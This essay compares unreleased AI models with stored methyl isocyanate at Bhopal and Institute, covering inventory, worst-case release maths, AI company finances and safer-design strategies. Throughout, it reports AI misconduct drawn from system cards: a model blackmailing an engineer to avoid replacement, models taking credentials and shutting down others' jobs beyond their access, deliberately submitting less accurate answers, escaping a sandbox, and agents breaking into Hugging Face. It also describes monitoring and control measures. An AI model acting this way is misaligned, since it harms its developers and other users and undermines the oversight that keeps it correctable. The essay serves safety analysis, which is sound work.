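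Anthropic said most of this happened because early versions were far too willing to follow harmful standing instructions. These versions would readily plan a terrorist attack when prompted. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic had also accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It put the dataset back, made several rounds of other changes, and judged that the finished model was about as cautious as its predecessors.

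That judgement rests on weaker evidence than Apollo's warning did. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, so it relied on similar scenarios of its own. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also raises the possibility that the obedience problem hid subtler faults, because an audit that turns up many obvious faults leaves no time to look for others. In a contrived test where its only options were to accept replacement or blackmail an engineer, the finished model still chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when its replacement shared its values.

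Properly made carbaryl contains no free methyl isocyanate (MIC), because the reaction turns the MIC into another substance. A finished model, however, is the early version with its numbers adjusted, and some of the behaviour that worried the testers can survive the adjustment.

The evidence on Claude Mythos Preview is better, because much of it comes from real work. Anthropic's April 2026 system card describes a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In several cases, a version searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately not given it. When a researcher asked one version to end a single test job, it also shut down everyone else's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. In another case, the model got an exact answer by a forbidden method and then reasoned that the answer it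 submitted should not be too accurate.

Anthropic adjusted the training several times to address such behaviour, and found no clear case of concealment in the final version. But staff had used that version for less than six weeks when the card came out, so part of the improvement may only reflect less time in use. Anthropic's automated tests are also poor at imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which the trouble occurred. The company admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff.

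Unlike MIC, a model can differ in what it is able to do and what it tends to do. Even the early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less capable model. They still worried Anthropic because they were more skilled and because staff trusted them with more. An unreleased model can therefore behave better than the released one and still be more dangerous.

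The "helpful-only" versions that companies keep for research are a closer match to a stored chemical. According to the same system card, Anthropic's version has no safeguards, so it is more hazardous than the product by design.

### What happens to the stock

A pesticide plant uses up its MIC as it makes carbaryl, but a model is unchanged after it writes code or prepares training data for its successor, so the company then has two models to guard. Copying makes the AI case worse. Union Carbide had to buy more chlorine and methylamine and run the unit for longer to fill a second tank with MIC, but anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them, and the copy works as well as the original.

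Model weights that nobody is running are much safer to store than MIC. The MIC in tank 610 reacted by itself once water got in, whereas a file on a disk is dangerous only if someone steals it. This weakens the comparison a good deal, because the Bhopal disaster happened at a unit that had been shut for weeks.

A running model, unlike stored MIC, could search for weaknesses in its containment. MIC escapes only when equipment fails or somebody makes a mistake. Small leaks were fairly common at Institute, where the National Research Council counts 43 reported leaks between 1989 and 1993. None was of more than ten pounds, and 30 were of less than one pound.

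A model can study its containment and look for a way out, which chemical engineers don't have to plan for when they design a tank. Anthropic's testers told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sealed computer and message the researcher in charge. It found a way onto the open internet in several steps and sent the message, which the researcher received by email. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. The sealed computer was separate from the system that held the model's weights, and nothing in the test suggested that the model could reach them.

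Using a model also conflicts with containing it. A plant can use MIC without letting it out of pipes and vessels, but an AI agent that does research has to read files, send commands and often fetch software from elsewhere. Sealing it off completely would make it much less useful.

In other respects a running model is easier to manage than MIC. The developer can change its instructions, cut its connections or switch it off. OpenAI found that ordinary customer settings could reduce attacks more than a hundredfold, but MIC is equally poisonous whoever holds it. Companies can also protect themselves by fixing the flaws a model would exploit, whereas the people of Bhopal could not make their lungs resistant to MIC.

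### From staff to customers

Many unreleased models are intended for customers, whereas MIC was never meant to be sprayed on crops. The shortest documented gap is six weeks, between the first staff use of Mythos Preview and its release to partners. The gap was six months for GPT-4 and more than a year for OpenAI's Voice Engine. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, but in June, less than four months after staff began using it, the company released Claude Fable 5, one of two configurations of a newer model (Anthropic, 2026). Research models such as OpenAI's Internal Model 1 may never reach customers.

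MIC usually moved through the plant faster. The plant at Institute kept up to 200,000 pounds, about ten days of normal production or three days at a high rate.

"Intermediate" is a poor name for a model that is a few weeks from sale, and any danger that comes specifically from its being unreleased will soon end. But release doesn't make the weights harmless. The Bhopal plant eliminated its MIC hazard by turning the last of the chemical into carbaryl, whereas a company that releases a model still has the same weights on its computers. Its staff can go on using them without the safeguards that apply to customers, and customers start running the model too. The main safety gain from release is that outsiders can examine the model.

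### The worst case at Institute

The French company Rhône-Poulenc, which bought the Institute plant from Union Carbide in 1986, estimated what would happen if its underground storage tank lost all its MIC. The tank held 253,600 pounds (about 115 tonnes), nearly three times as much as tank 610 at Bhopal. Up to nine miles from the plant, the distance to West Virginia's capital, Charleston, the concentration would exceed five parts per million, the limit for danger to life after an hour. Up to 28 miles away, it would exceed 0.5 parts per million, enough to cause serious or irreversible harm. Measured by the limit for serious harm, MIC had the widest danger zone of any chemical in the valley.

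The valley's chemical plants presented their worst cases at a public workshop in June 1994, two years before the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its rule. EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), a guide for companies that distribute chemicals, shows how to use the quantity of a chemical to estimate how far a release could cause harm. The calculation starts with the largest amount in any single vessel. The company has to assume that all of it escapes at ground level in a light wind and very stable air, which let the cloud stay concentrated. The company can count a wall around the tank as protection, but not scrubbers, sprays or valves, because those have to work at the right moment. The calculation doesn't include the probability of such an accident, and the company doesn't have to explain what would cause it.

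For a liquid, the method treats the spill as a pool one centimetre deep and estimates how fast it evaporates:

Q = 1.4 × E × F × M

Here Q is the evaporation rate in pounds a minute, M is the weight spilled in pounds, F converts that weight into the area of the pool, and E reflects how readily the liquid evaporates. For MIC at 25°C, E is 0.079 and F is 0.52. With the Institute quantity, this gives

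Q = 1.4 × 0.079 × 0.52 × 253,600 ≈ 14,600 pounds a minute

The pool would cover about three acres and evaporate in roughly 17 minutes. On a day hot enough to boil MIC, E rises to 0.13 and the pool would evaporate in about 11 minutes.

The remaining step is to find how far the cloud drifts before the air dilutes it below the limit. For gases such as chlorine and phosgene, EPA uses

D = a × Qᵇ

where D is the distance in miles, and a and b depend on the gas and the terrain. The exponent b lies between 0.43 and 0.56, so the distance grows roughly with the square root of the release rate, and four times as much gas travels about twice as far. Rhône-Poulenc's two distances fit a similar pattern. The lower limit is a tenth of the higher one, and the cloud goes about three times as far before it falls below it.

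The answer depends partly on conventions. If a closed valve connects two tanks, EPA lets the company ignore the smaller one. EPA's tables stop at 25 miles, short of the 28 miles in the Institute estimate. EPA (1999) also warns in its general guidance that one common computer program gives no distances beyond six miles.

Experts have also changed their minds about how much MIC is dangerous. The Institute estimate used emergency limits of 5 and 0.5 parts per million, but OSHA now lists 1.5 and 0.25. If the square-root pattern holds, the nine miles would become about 16 with the same tank. A separate official threshold, for air that is immediately dangerous to life or health, fell from 20 parts per million to 3 in 1994. *Immediately Dangerous to Life or Health (IDLH) Value Profile* (Dotson, Maier and colleagues, 2016) lowered it to 0.12 because of harm to pregnant animals and their young. But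 in each case anyone can see which number changed and redo the calculation.

Such a calculation is possible because a tank holds a fixed weight of MIC and the gas gets thinner as it spreads. A model has neither limit, because people can copy it without using it up, and an attack over the internet doesn't weaken with distance.

Developers can imitate parts of EPA's method. They can test a model with its safeguards off, much as EPA refuses to count scrubbers. Anthropic also has something like EPA's limits for harm, since its compliance framework counts more than 50 deaths in one incident, or a billion dollars of damage, as catastrophic. But there is no agreed way to estimate from a model's properties how much damage it could do. The number of weights determines the file's size, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. The number of copies depends on how many computers the user has, and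 the harm depends on what those copies can reach, what their goal is and how well the targets are defended.

EPA's worst case is useful because it may overestimate the distance, whereas capability tests may underestimate what a model can do. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but could not complete one on industrial equipment. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic's system card treats the results as a lower bound on its abilities.

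AI companies describe the risk in words because they have no calculation for it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally listed the risk from misalignment as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. It raised the rating to "low" for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Someone living near a chemical plant can use EPA's tables to check the company's distance, but a reader of the June system card could not work out which of the two ratings was right.

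## Whether the hazard grows without customers

Chemical plant owners track both what they store and what they sell, so it is possible to check whether the hazard rises and falls with sales. Over weeks or months, the stock of MIC at Institute and Bhopal had little to do with demand, but over decades, Union Carbide and its successors made MIC only while somebody wanted the pesticides made from it. AI companies seem to follow a similar pattern, though investors can fund them for far longer than a tank of MIC lasts.

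### Days of supply

The Institute plant held up to 200,000 pounds of MIC, and its pesticide units used anywhere from 5,000 to 100,000 pounds a day. Dividing the stock by the daily use gives

200,000 ÷ 5,000 = 40 days

200,000 ÷ 100,000 = 2 days

Demand could therefore change twentyfold while the tanks stayed full, so a burst tank would have released the same amount whatever the demand.

The National Research Council's figures of ten days of normal production and three days of high production work out to 20,000 and 67,000 pounds a day, so the extremes were probably unusual. The 200,000 pounds was also a maximum, and the actual amount varied below it. Stored MIC builds up when the pesticide units use less than the MIC unit makes, so the tanks were likely to be fullest when demand was weak.

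### Falling sales at Bhopal

The Bhopal plant was licensed to make 5,000 tons of MIC-based pesticides a year, but the most it ever made was 2,704 tons, in 1981, according to *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, an Indian business-school case study from the IBS Center for Management Research. By 1983 output had fallen 39%, to 1,657 tons. Soon after the accident, Alexander's Time magazine article *A Calamity for Union Carbide* reported that the plant's sales had dropped 23% the year before, to $17 million.

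Sources differ on how idle the plant was. Alexander says it ran at less than a third of capacity, which roughly matches the 1983 output divided by the licensed amount. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Lessons for Technological Decision-Makers*, say it ran at barely half. They may have used a different measure of capacity, but they agree that demand fell sharply after 1981.

The stock of MIC did not shrink as sales fell. Jayaprakash, in *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, quotes the Indian subsidiary's explanation that it stopped the MIC unit in October 1984 because it had made enough. At that point tank 610 held 41 tonnes and tank 611 held 43. A tonne of MIC makes about three and a half tonnes of carbaryl. If carbaryl was the plant's only product and no MIC was wasted, those 84 tonnes would have lasted about 40 days at the 1981 production rate and about 65 days at the 1983 rate.

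Then the carbaryl unit stood idle as well, from 22 October to 24 November. When it restarted, it drew MIC from tank 611. Staff tried to switch to tank 610 on 30 November but could not raise the pressure in it, so its MIC stayed there until the accident two days later. If demand had been strong, tank 610 might still have held MIC, because the plant would have refilled it, but the MIC would have spent less time there.

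Time in storage mattered. In July 1984, Union Carbide's safety experts surveyed its Institute plant and warned that tanks used for long-term storage "tend to get less attention" and that staff sample them less often, so contamination can go unnoticed. Jayaprakash, who writes from a survivors' campaign and is openly hostile to the company, quotes the warning from the company's own report. At Bhopal, there is no record that anyone analysed the contents of tank 610 after 19 October.

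Poor sales also weakened the plant's safety measures. Ayres and Rohatgi write that the plant lowered its staffing levels and educational standards once it began losing money, and that the refrigeration was off, apparently to save electricity. According to the case study, between half and two thirds of the skilled engineers who had been there since the project stage had left by 1983. The plant lost 50 million rupees in the first ten months of 1984, and Union Carbide tried to sell it but found no buyer in India.

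The loss of customers therefore left the hazard at Bhopal about as large as before and made an accident more likely.

### How MIC production ended

Even so, the stock existed because of demand, or at least the demand Union Carbide expected. The authorities first approved the Bhopal plant only to mix pesticides from ingredients made elsewhere, with small amounts of MIC imported from the parent company. Competition from other chemical firms led the subsidiary to make its own ingredients (Broughton, 2005, *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*). At Institute, Union Carbide started a second, larger MIC unit in 1978 because demand for aldicarb was growing and the company was changing how it made carbaryl.

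Capacity also shrank when customers left, but slowly. Outside customers began to leave after the 1984 accident, when Union Carbide curtailed its shipments to them. In 1993 Rhône-Poulenc, then the plant's owner, cut its capacity to make MIC by more than 80%, to 22 million pounds a year. The National Research Council says the loss of DuPont and other customers largely justified the cut. So for several years the plant could make far more MIC than anyone was likely to want.

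The stock apparently fell much less than the capacity. Before the change, the plant kept MIC for outside buyers in batches of 240,000 pounds. Its later ceiling of 200,000 pounds was only a sixth lower. The two figures may not cover exactly the same tanks, but even with fewer customers the plant still needed a reserve to smooth out production.

After that, the plant began to lose its own products. An explosion in August 2008 killed two workers and stopped production. In March 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to ban carbofuran, one of the pesticides made from MIC, and Bayer, which by then owned the plant, kept only aldicarb and carbaryl. MIC production that year was 9 million pounds, well under half of capacity. Bayer also planned to store less MIC for safety reasons. In 2010 it agreed to stop making aldicarb by 2014, and in January 2011 it said that some of these pesticides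 were no longer economically viable.

Bayer had planned to make MIC until the middle of 2012 and then stop because the market was shrinking. Residents sued, and a court issued a preliminary injunction. In March 2011 the company gave up making MIC because it could no longer restart in time for the growing season. The lawsuit therefore ended production about a year earlier than planned.

### How AI companies divide their computing power

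Model weights don't run out, so nobody can measure a company's supply of them in days. The closest thing to a chemical plant's production is making new and stronger models, which takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. The same chips can also run models for customers, so how a company splits them gives some idea of how far its research depends on current use.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research, including training, and serving users. Research had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI breaks down that year's spending into $3 billion for training, $1 billion for other research and $1.8 billion for serving users, so research took a little over two thirds.

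These are outside estimates, based partly on press reports. Another Epoch AI piece, *Can AI companies become profitable?*, assumes that serving users takes 40% of OpenAI's computing power. Anthropic seems to have favoured research more, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that most of the company's 2025 computing expenses went to research and training.

Research can grow even as its share of computing falls. OpenAI's bill for rented computing power was $16.3 billion in 2025. Half of that is about $8 billion, roughly double what it spent on research computing the year before. Its customer base and its research grew together, and the figures alone can't show which caused the other.

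Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of finished models. Much of a developer's computing therefore has no direct connection to a product, although the company hopes to learn something that will improve one.

OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts. If half its users left, it would still have the chips and owe the rent, and it could give the spare capacity to its researchers. Losing customers might therefore speed up research for a while, much as weak demand left more MIC in the tanks. OpenAI couldn't reassign every chip that runs its models, because partners such as Microsoft control some of them.

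### Who pays for the research

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted costs were therefore $20.9 billion:

10 ÷ (10 + 10.9) ≈ 0.48

Customers covered a little under half of OpenAI's costs, up from about 40% in the second quarter. This adjusted figure omits some costs, including $2.6 billion in shares that OpenAI paid its staff, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. With the shares included, customers covered about 43%.

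Anthropic's position was very different. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes its figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating costs, including pay in shares | $23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Share of those costs that revenue covered | 43% | 97% |

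The two companies count sales through partners differently, and Anthropic's costs include $2 billion of unusual charges for matching employees' charitable donations, but these differences are too small to close the gap. OpenAI needed investors to cover more than half of its costs, while Anthropic hardly needed them that quarter.

Investors seem to have paid for most of OpenAI's research. Revenue covered nearly half of the company's total costs, but those include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $12.5 billion in an average quarter. If half of that still went to serving users, it cost about $6 billion a quarter. That would leave less than $4 billion of revenue for nearly $15 billion of other costs, enough to cover roughly a quarter of them. This estimate is rough because it applies the 2025 split of computing spending to 2026.

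By the same calculation, if OpenAI lost every customer, it would need less than $4 billion more a quarter from investors once its contracts ran out. Investors already supply much more than that.

Investors put money into OpenAI because they expect it to gain many more customers, so they would be unlikely to keep funding it if customers left in large numbers. A company therefore depends on its customers much more than its accounts show. Union Carbide India similarly built a plant licensed to produce 5,000 tons because it expected sales that never came.

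Anthropic's contracts depend even more heavily on future sales. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It can meet those commitments only if its sales grow several times over or investors provide far more money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* says rapid growth in revenue and funding lets both companies add computing power faster than the rest of the world.

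At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With no revenue, that would cover operating costs at the third-quarter rate for about two years. Lenders might withdraw the credit, and the new contracts will raise costs, so the period would be shorter, but still much longer than the 65 days' supply in the tanks at Bhopal.

Some of those investors may be paying for internal models as much as for products. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, describes using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Under that plan, the model that matters most to the company's value could be one that only its staff use, though investors still expect it to lead to sales.

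### Progress that comes before customers

Companies can make models more capable without adding users or chips by finding better methods, which is called algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that it has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts how well the company's models predict text, a rough early guide to how strong a model will be after further training.

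The chart includes three models that Anthropic had not released, dated August, September and November 2026. No customer had used the November model, which scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best one on sale, on Anthropic's measure of overall ability (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

Training such models may also be cheaper than outsiders assumed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A company with shrinking sales could presumably keep paying for training runs of that size for some time. But that figure excludes the many experiments needed to find the better methods, and Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

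Unreleased models have also produced results that anyone can check. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Most experts had thought the time needed must grow at least about as fast as the square of the list's length. The paper lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. This has no practical use, but it refutes an assumption that much other work relied on. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it.

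A proof is harmless, but it shows that a model can gain a rare ability before the public can use it. The models that broke into Hugging Face showed the same for hacking. In each case, the model had no customers, but its developer had millions. These cases are therefore good evidence that a particular model can become capable before it is adopted, but much weaker evidence about whether capability would keep rising if nobody bought AI at all.

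Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it reached its goal, is a partial test of whether the hazard grows without customers. It shows that investors will fund AI research at a company with nothing to sell. It is weaker evidence that such a company can build a capable model, because outsiders can't easily compare its unreleased models with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its investors may also be willing to wait only because other AI companies have shown how much money a strong model can earn.

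### What research gets from a large market

Better methods may need more and more chips, because some save little computing power in a small experiment and a great deal in a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In a tiny training run of about 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed a sixth of the LSTM's computing power to reach the same result. At 10¹⁷ operations it needed 1/28, and researchers estimate that it needed about 1/91 at the scale its inventors used in 2017.

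If most discoveries are like this, a company that could no longer afford more chips would also get less from its new ideas. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would come from larger budgets, and so indirectly from current and expected customers.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the principle but expects the effect to be small. The paper is about whether AI could improve itself very rapidly on a fixed supply of chips. He thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in computing power to distort the result much. He is guessing about what companies do, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. Even if he is right, a company with a fixed supply of chips might keep improving its models for a year or two and then run short of ideas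 that work at that scale.

Users' requests also show a company what people want done, and their complaints show where the model fails. A developer that lost its customers would probably fall behind first in fields such as law, management and medicine, which depend on the kind of unwritten knowledge Steve Newman described.

A model's skill at hacking, programming and mathematics depends much less on customers. A computer can check whether an attack retrieved a hidden string, whether a program runs or whether a proof is valid, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts without any users. Some of the abilities most dangerous to outsiders are therefore among those that depend least on customers.

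### If the money stopped

Revenue at both companies has been rising, so it is still unclear how strongly the hazard depends on customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, which is still fast. A fall in revenue lasting several years would be a much better test.

A fall in revenue alone would show how patient investors are. If they kept funding the companies and internal models kept improving at the same rate, current customers would turn out to matter little, and the hazard could grow for as long as investors believed in a future market. If investment fell too, the companies would have to spend their reserves. Little might change in the first year or two, because Anthropic has so much cash and OpenAI has long-term chip contracts. It would become clear only later whether they had to stop training stronger models.

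During such a slump, the share of computing power that a company uses for research would be misleading, because it would rise as users left even if the company was cutting its research. The total amount of research computing would be more informative. Anthropic has begun to release figures on how it allocates computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and a series of such figures through a downturn would be valuable.

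I expect a long slump would slow the growth of the hazard considerably. Training and experiments are too expensive for companies to continue indefinitely without customers, or investors who expect customers. But a government might take over the funding for military reasons, as governments have done with other weapons research, and then consumer demand would no longer matter.

A slump in sales would not remove existing models. Storing them costs almost nothing, and a company in trouble would have good reason to keep or sell its most valuable property. The staff who guard the weights and monitor the models cost much more and bring in no revenue. When sales fell at Bhopal, the plant cut spending on staff and refrigeration while the methyl isocyanate (MIC) stayed in the tanks.

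## Whether the dangerous stock can be reduced

Union Carbide could have sold just as much carbaryl while storing far less methyl isocyanate (MIC), and it had previously made carbaryl without MIC for 17 years. AI developers have fewer ways to reduce their stock of unreleased models. Most of the measures OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026 either guarded existing models or slowed the arrival of new ones.

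### Kletz's four strategies

Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at Imperial Chemical Industries, set out the idea in a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people, and in 1976 a chemical release at Seveso, near Milan, had made many others ill. As the National Research Council recounts, Kletz questioned why factories stored so much flammable and poisonous material and why they ran processes at such high temperatures and pressures. He wanted engineers to try to remove a hazard before paying for equipment to control it.

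Engineers later sorted the ways of doing this into four strategies:

- **Substitute:** use a less hazardous material or reaction, such as water in place of a flammable solvent.
- **Minimise:** keep the smallest quantity that the process can work with.
- **Moderate:** dilute or cool the material, run the process under milder conditions, or build the plant far from people.
- **Simplify:** remove needless complexity, so that operators make fewer mistakes.

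If some hazard remains, engineers add three weaker layers of control. Passive controls, such as a wall around a tank to contain spills, work without anything having to move or switch on. Active controls, such as sprinklers and alarms, have to respond at the right moment. Procedural controls depend on people following their training and the rules. Bhopal had many active controls, but the main ones were out of use on the night of the accident.

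Every layer can make an accident less likely, but only inherently safer design firmly limits how severe the worst accident can be. A plant with one tonne of MIC can't release forty, however badly its staff behave. Engineers say "safer" and never "safe" because a change that removes one hazard may leave others or add new ones.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Some engineers call a vessel strong enough to hold a runaway reaction inherently safer, while others call it a passive control because the pressure is still there. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body, counts a process as inherently safer only if the reduction in hazard is "permanent and inseparable" from it. That test is useful for AI because a company can reverse many precautions in minutes.

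### Carbaryl without MIC

From 1961 to 1977, the plant at Institute made carbaryl by a different route. 1-naphthol reacted with phosgene to give a compound called a chloroformate, which then reacted with methylamine:

C₁₀H₇OH + COCl₂ → C₁₀H₇OCOCl + HCl

C₁₀H₇OCOCl + CH₃NH₂ → CH₃NHCOOC₁₀H₇ + HCl

These are the same three ingredients that the Bhopal plant used, in a different order. MIC forms only if the phosgene reacts with the methylamine before the naphthol. Both routes need phosgene, so the older one avoided only one of the two poisonous gases. It also relied on intermediates from elsewhere, so some of the dangerous work may have happened at other sites.

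Union Carbide switched to making carbaryl with MIC in 1978. According to the National Research Council, it did so because the chloroformate process was highly corrosive, produced a lot of waste and had a lower yield. With MIC, 92% of the naphthol ended up as carbaryl, compared with 86% before. These were sensible reasons for a manufacturer, and less waste is good for the neighbours too. But the change brought MIC into a product that had not needed it. Carbaryl became the plant's largest use of MIC, and at one point Institute was making 40 million pounds of MIC a year.

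### Using MIC as soon as it forms

DuPont kept MIC in its process but did without a storage tank. It developed its method in 1985, after the Bhopal disaster had interrupted its supply from Union Carbide. Methylamine and carbon monoxide combine to give N-methylformamide, which then reacts with oxygen at very high temperature over palladium:

CH₃NH₂ + CO → CH₃NHCHO

2 CH₃NHCHO + O₂ → 2 CH₃NCO + 2 H₂O

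The second reaction produces water alongside the MIC, and water set off the reaction in tank 610. DuPont therefore feeds the gas almost immediately into the next stage, where it becomes one of two other pesticides. Only a small amount of MIC exists at any time, and the process needs no phosgene.

The owners of the Institute plant knew about this method and others. Bayer told the National Research Council's committee that it had identified 29 routes to MIC and evaluated four of them in more detail.

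| Route | What it avoids | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroformate route to carbaryl | MIC | Corrosion, more waste and a lower yield |
| DuPont's route to MIC | Stored MIC and phosgene | Less pure MIC, by Bayer's analysis |
| Cyanate route to MIC, used in Asia | Phosgene | Needs storage, and leaves about 1.5 kg of solid waste per kg of MIC |
| Bayer's own route at Dormagen, Germany, 1971–2002 | Phosgene and chlorine | Large amounts of phenol to recover |
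| Route of the European company Enichem | Phosgene, if the plant makes one ingredient differently | Phenol to recycle or dispose of |

The last four methods produce MIC as a gas, while Institute's pesticide units were built for a liquid. Nobody had run any of these methods at Institute's scale. Purity mattered most for aldicarb, because impurities could spoil its coating on the gypsum granules and make the granules clump in farmers' equipment. Adopting DuPont's method would therefore have required a major redesign and made the product worse.

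Such obstacles are much smaller before anyone builds the plant, when engineers can still choose the chemistry and customers do not yet depend on a product with particular properties. When Rhône-Poulenc studied the alternatives at Institute, it already owned a working factory designed around liquid MIC.

### Bayer's smaller stock

Bayer took a less drastic course, keeping the process but storing less MIC. The explosion in August 2008 had thrown debris against a shield around an MIC tank. The shield, a passive control, protected the tank, but the plant was also lucky. According to the National Research Council, federal investigators found that the debris could have hit a vent pipe and released MIC.

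Bayer then planned to cut its stored MIC by 80% and to put the rest underground. The worst case for Institute's largest tank gives a rough idea of what such a cut achieves. Rhône-Poulenc had estimated that losing everything in the tank would endanger lives up to nine miles away. If the distance grows with the square root of the amount released, a fifth of the MIC would give

9 × √0.2 ≈ 4 miles

The area in danger would also have shrunk to about a fifth of its size. Charleston would have been well outside it, even if every valve and alarm had failed. The cut would not have made a leak less likely, and people living beside the fence would still have been in danger.

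Bayer gave up MIC production before it could restart with the smaller stock. Its Institute plant had been the only site in the United States that stored MIC in large quantities, so the country's largest MIC hazard ended for commercial and legal reasons as much as through engineering.

### No option was best on every count

The National Research Council concluded in a 2012 study that none of the options was best in every category. Bayer's existing process put neighbours at greater risk because of the stored MIC, but it produced much less wastewater than the alternatives and so did less damage to local rivers and streams.

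The paper also warned that a change can move a risk to somebody else. A plant that stores less of a chemical may need more deliveries, and a town along the route may be less prepared for a leak than the town with the factory. This warning applies less to DuPont's method, which makes the MIC where the plant uses it.

People also disagree about which risks matter most. An owner might accept a small chance of a spill to avoid a much larger chance of a fire, while the neighbours might want the opposite. The committee suggested that companies use decision analysis to make these preferences explicit. In its simplest form, each option gets a score

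S = Σ wₖ × sₖ

where s is how well the option does on criterion k, such as toxicity, waste or cost, and w is how much that criterion matters to the person judging. The arithmetic can't settle whose weights to use, but it does stop a company from hiding its choice of weights inside an overall safety rating.

Bayer told the committee that inherently safer design was an integral part of its safety management, but the committee found no explicit mention of it in the company's safety records. Bayer had reduced its stock anyway, though whether anyone considered safer design in a given review depended on who ran the review.

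### Counterparts for AI models

**Substitute.** The closest equivalent of the chloroformate route would be a model that does the company's work without the dangerous ability. Staff could use a weaker model for many internal jobs. This reduces the dangerous stock if the company never trains the stronger model, but a thief can still steal one that sits unused on a server. A weaker model is also the poorest replacement in the jobs companies most want to automate, such as AI research.

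A developer could also filter its training data. If a model is never trained on detailed instructions for making a pathogen, it should be less able to help somebody make one. Filtering looks more promising for narrow knowledge of this kind than for hacking, because a model needs the same understanding of code to find flaws in software as it does to fix them or write programs. A filtered model with internet access might still look up what it missed.

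**Minimise.** A company can keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them. This lowers the risk by giving thieves fewer places to look, but it barely reduces the hazard, because a single remaining copy is still a complete model. Removing four fifths of the MIC from a tank, by contrast, removes four fifths of what can escape. The number of agents running at once is more like a quantity of chemical. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents shared what they had found, and a cap on their number would probably have limited the damage.

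**Moderate.** Training a model to respect boundaries changes its weights, so it is more like making a chemical less hazardous than putting a fence around it. Doing this earlier shortens the time staff spend working with a badly behaved version. But the change isn't permanent, since someone with the weights can train the model to misbehave again. Running a model offline is like building a plant far from people, though a company can reconnect a computer far more easily than it can move a plant.

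Developers can **simplify** the computers where models run by removing shared services and unnecessary connections. They have no good way to do the same for the model itself, because they can't remove its hacking ability and keep its programming ability as reliably as an engineer can remove an unneeded pipe from a chemical plant.

### OpenAI's response to the break-in

By 23 July 2026, three days after OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, it had stopped all work with the family of research models responsible and locked down their weights. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys.

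OpenAI also removed the shared software service that the agents had turned into a message board and a way onto the internet. This is the clearest case of simplification in its response, because removing the service means agents can no longer exploit it.

Work on new models slowed too. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused model testing for two weeks and that some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold. The company didn't tell Reuters when the slowdown began.

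OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning from internal coding work to training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The monitors look for signs such as deception or attempts to get around a safeguard, and should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but according to the August technical report, people still had to order it. An hour is much shorter than the 13 hours or so that agents needed to gain administrator access at Hugging Face, but the system would only help if the monitor detected the problem and somebody acted on the alert, which did not happen in June.

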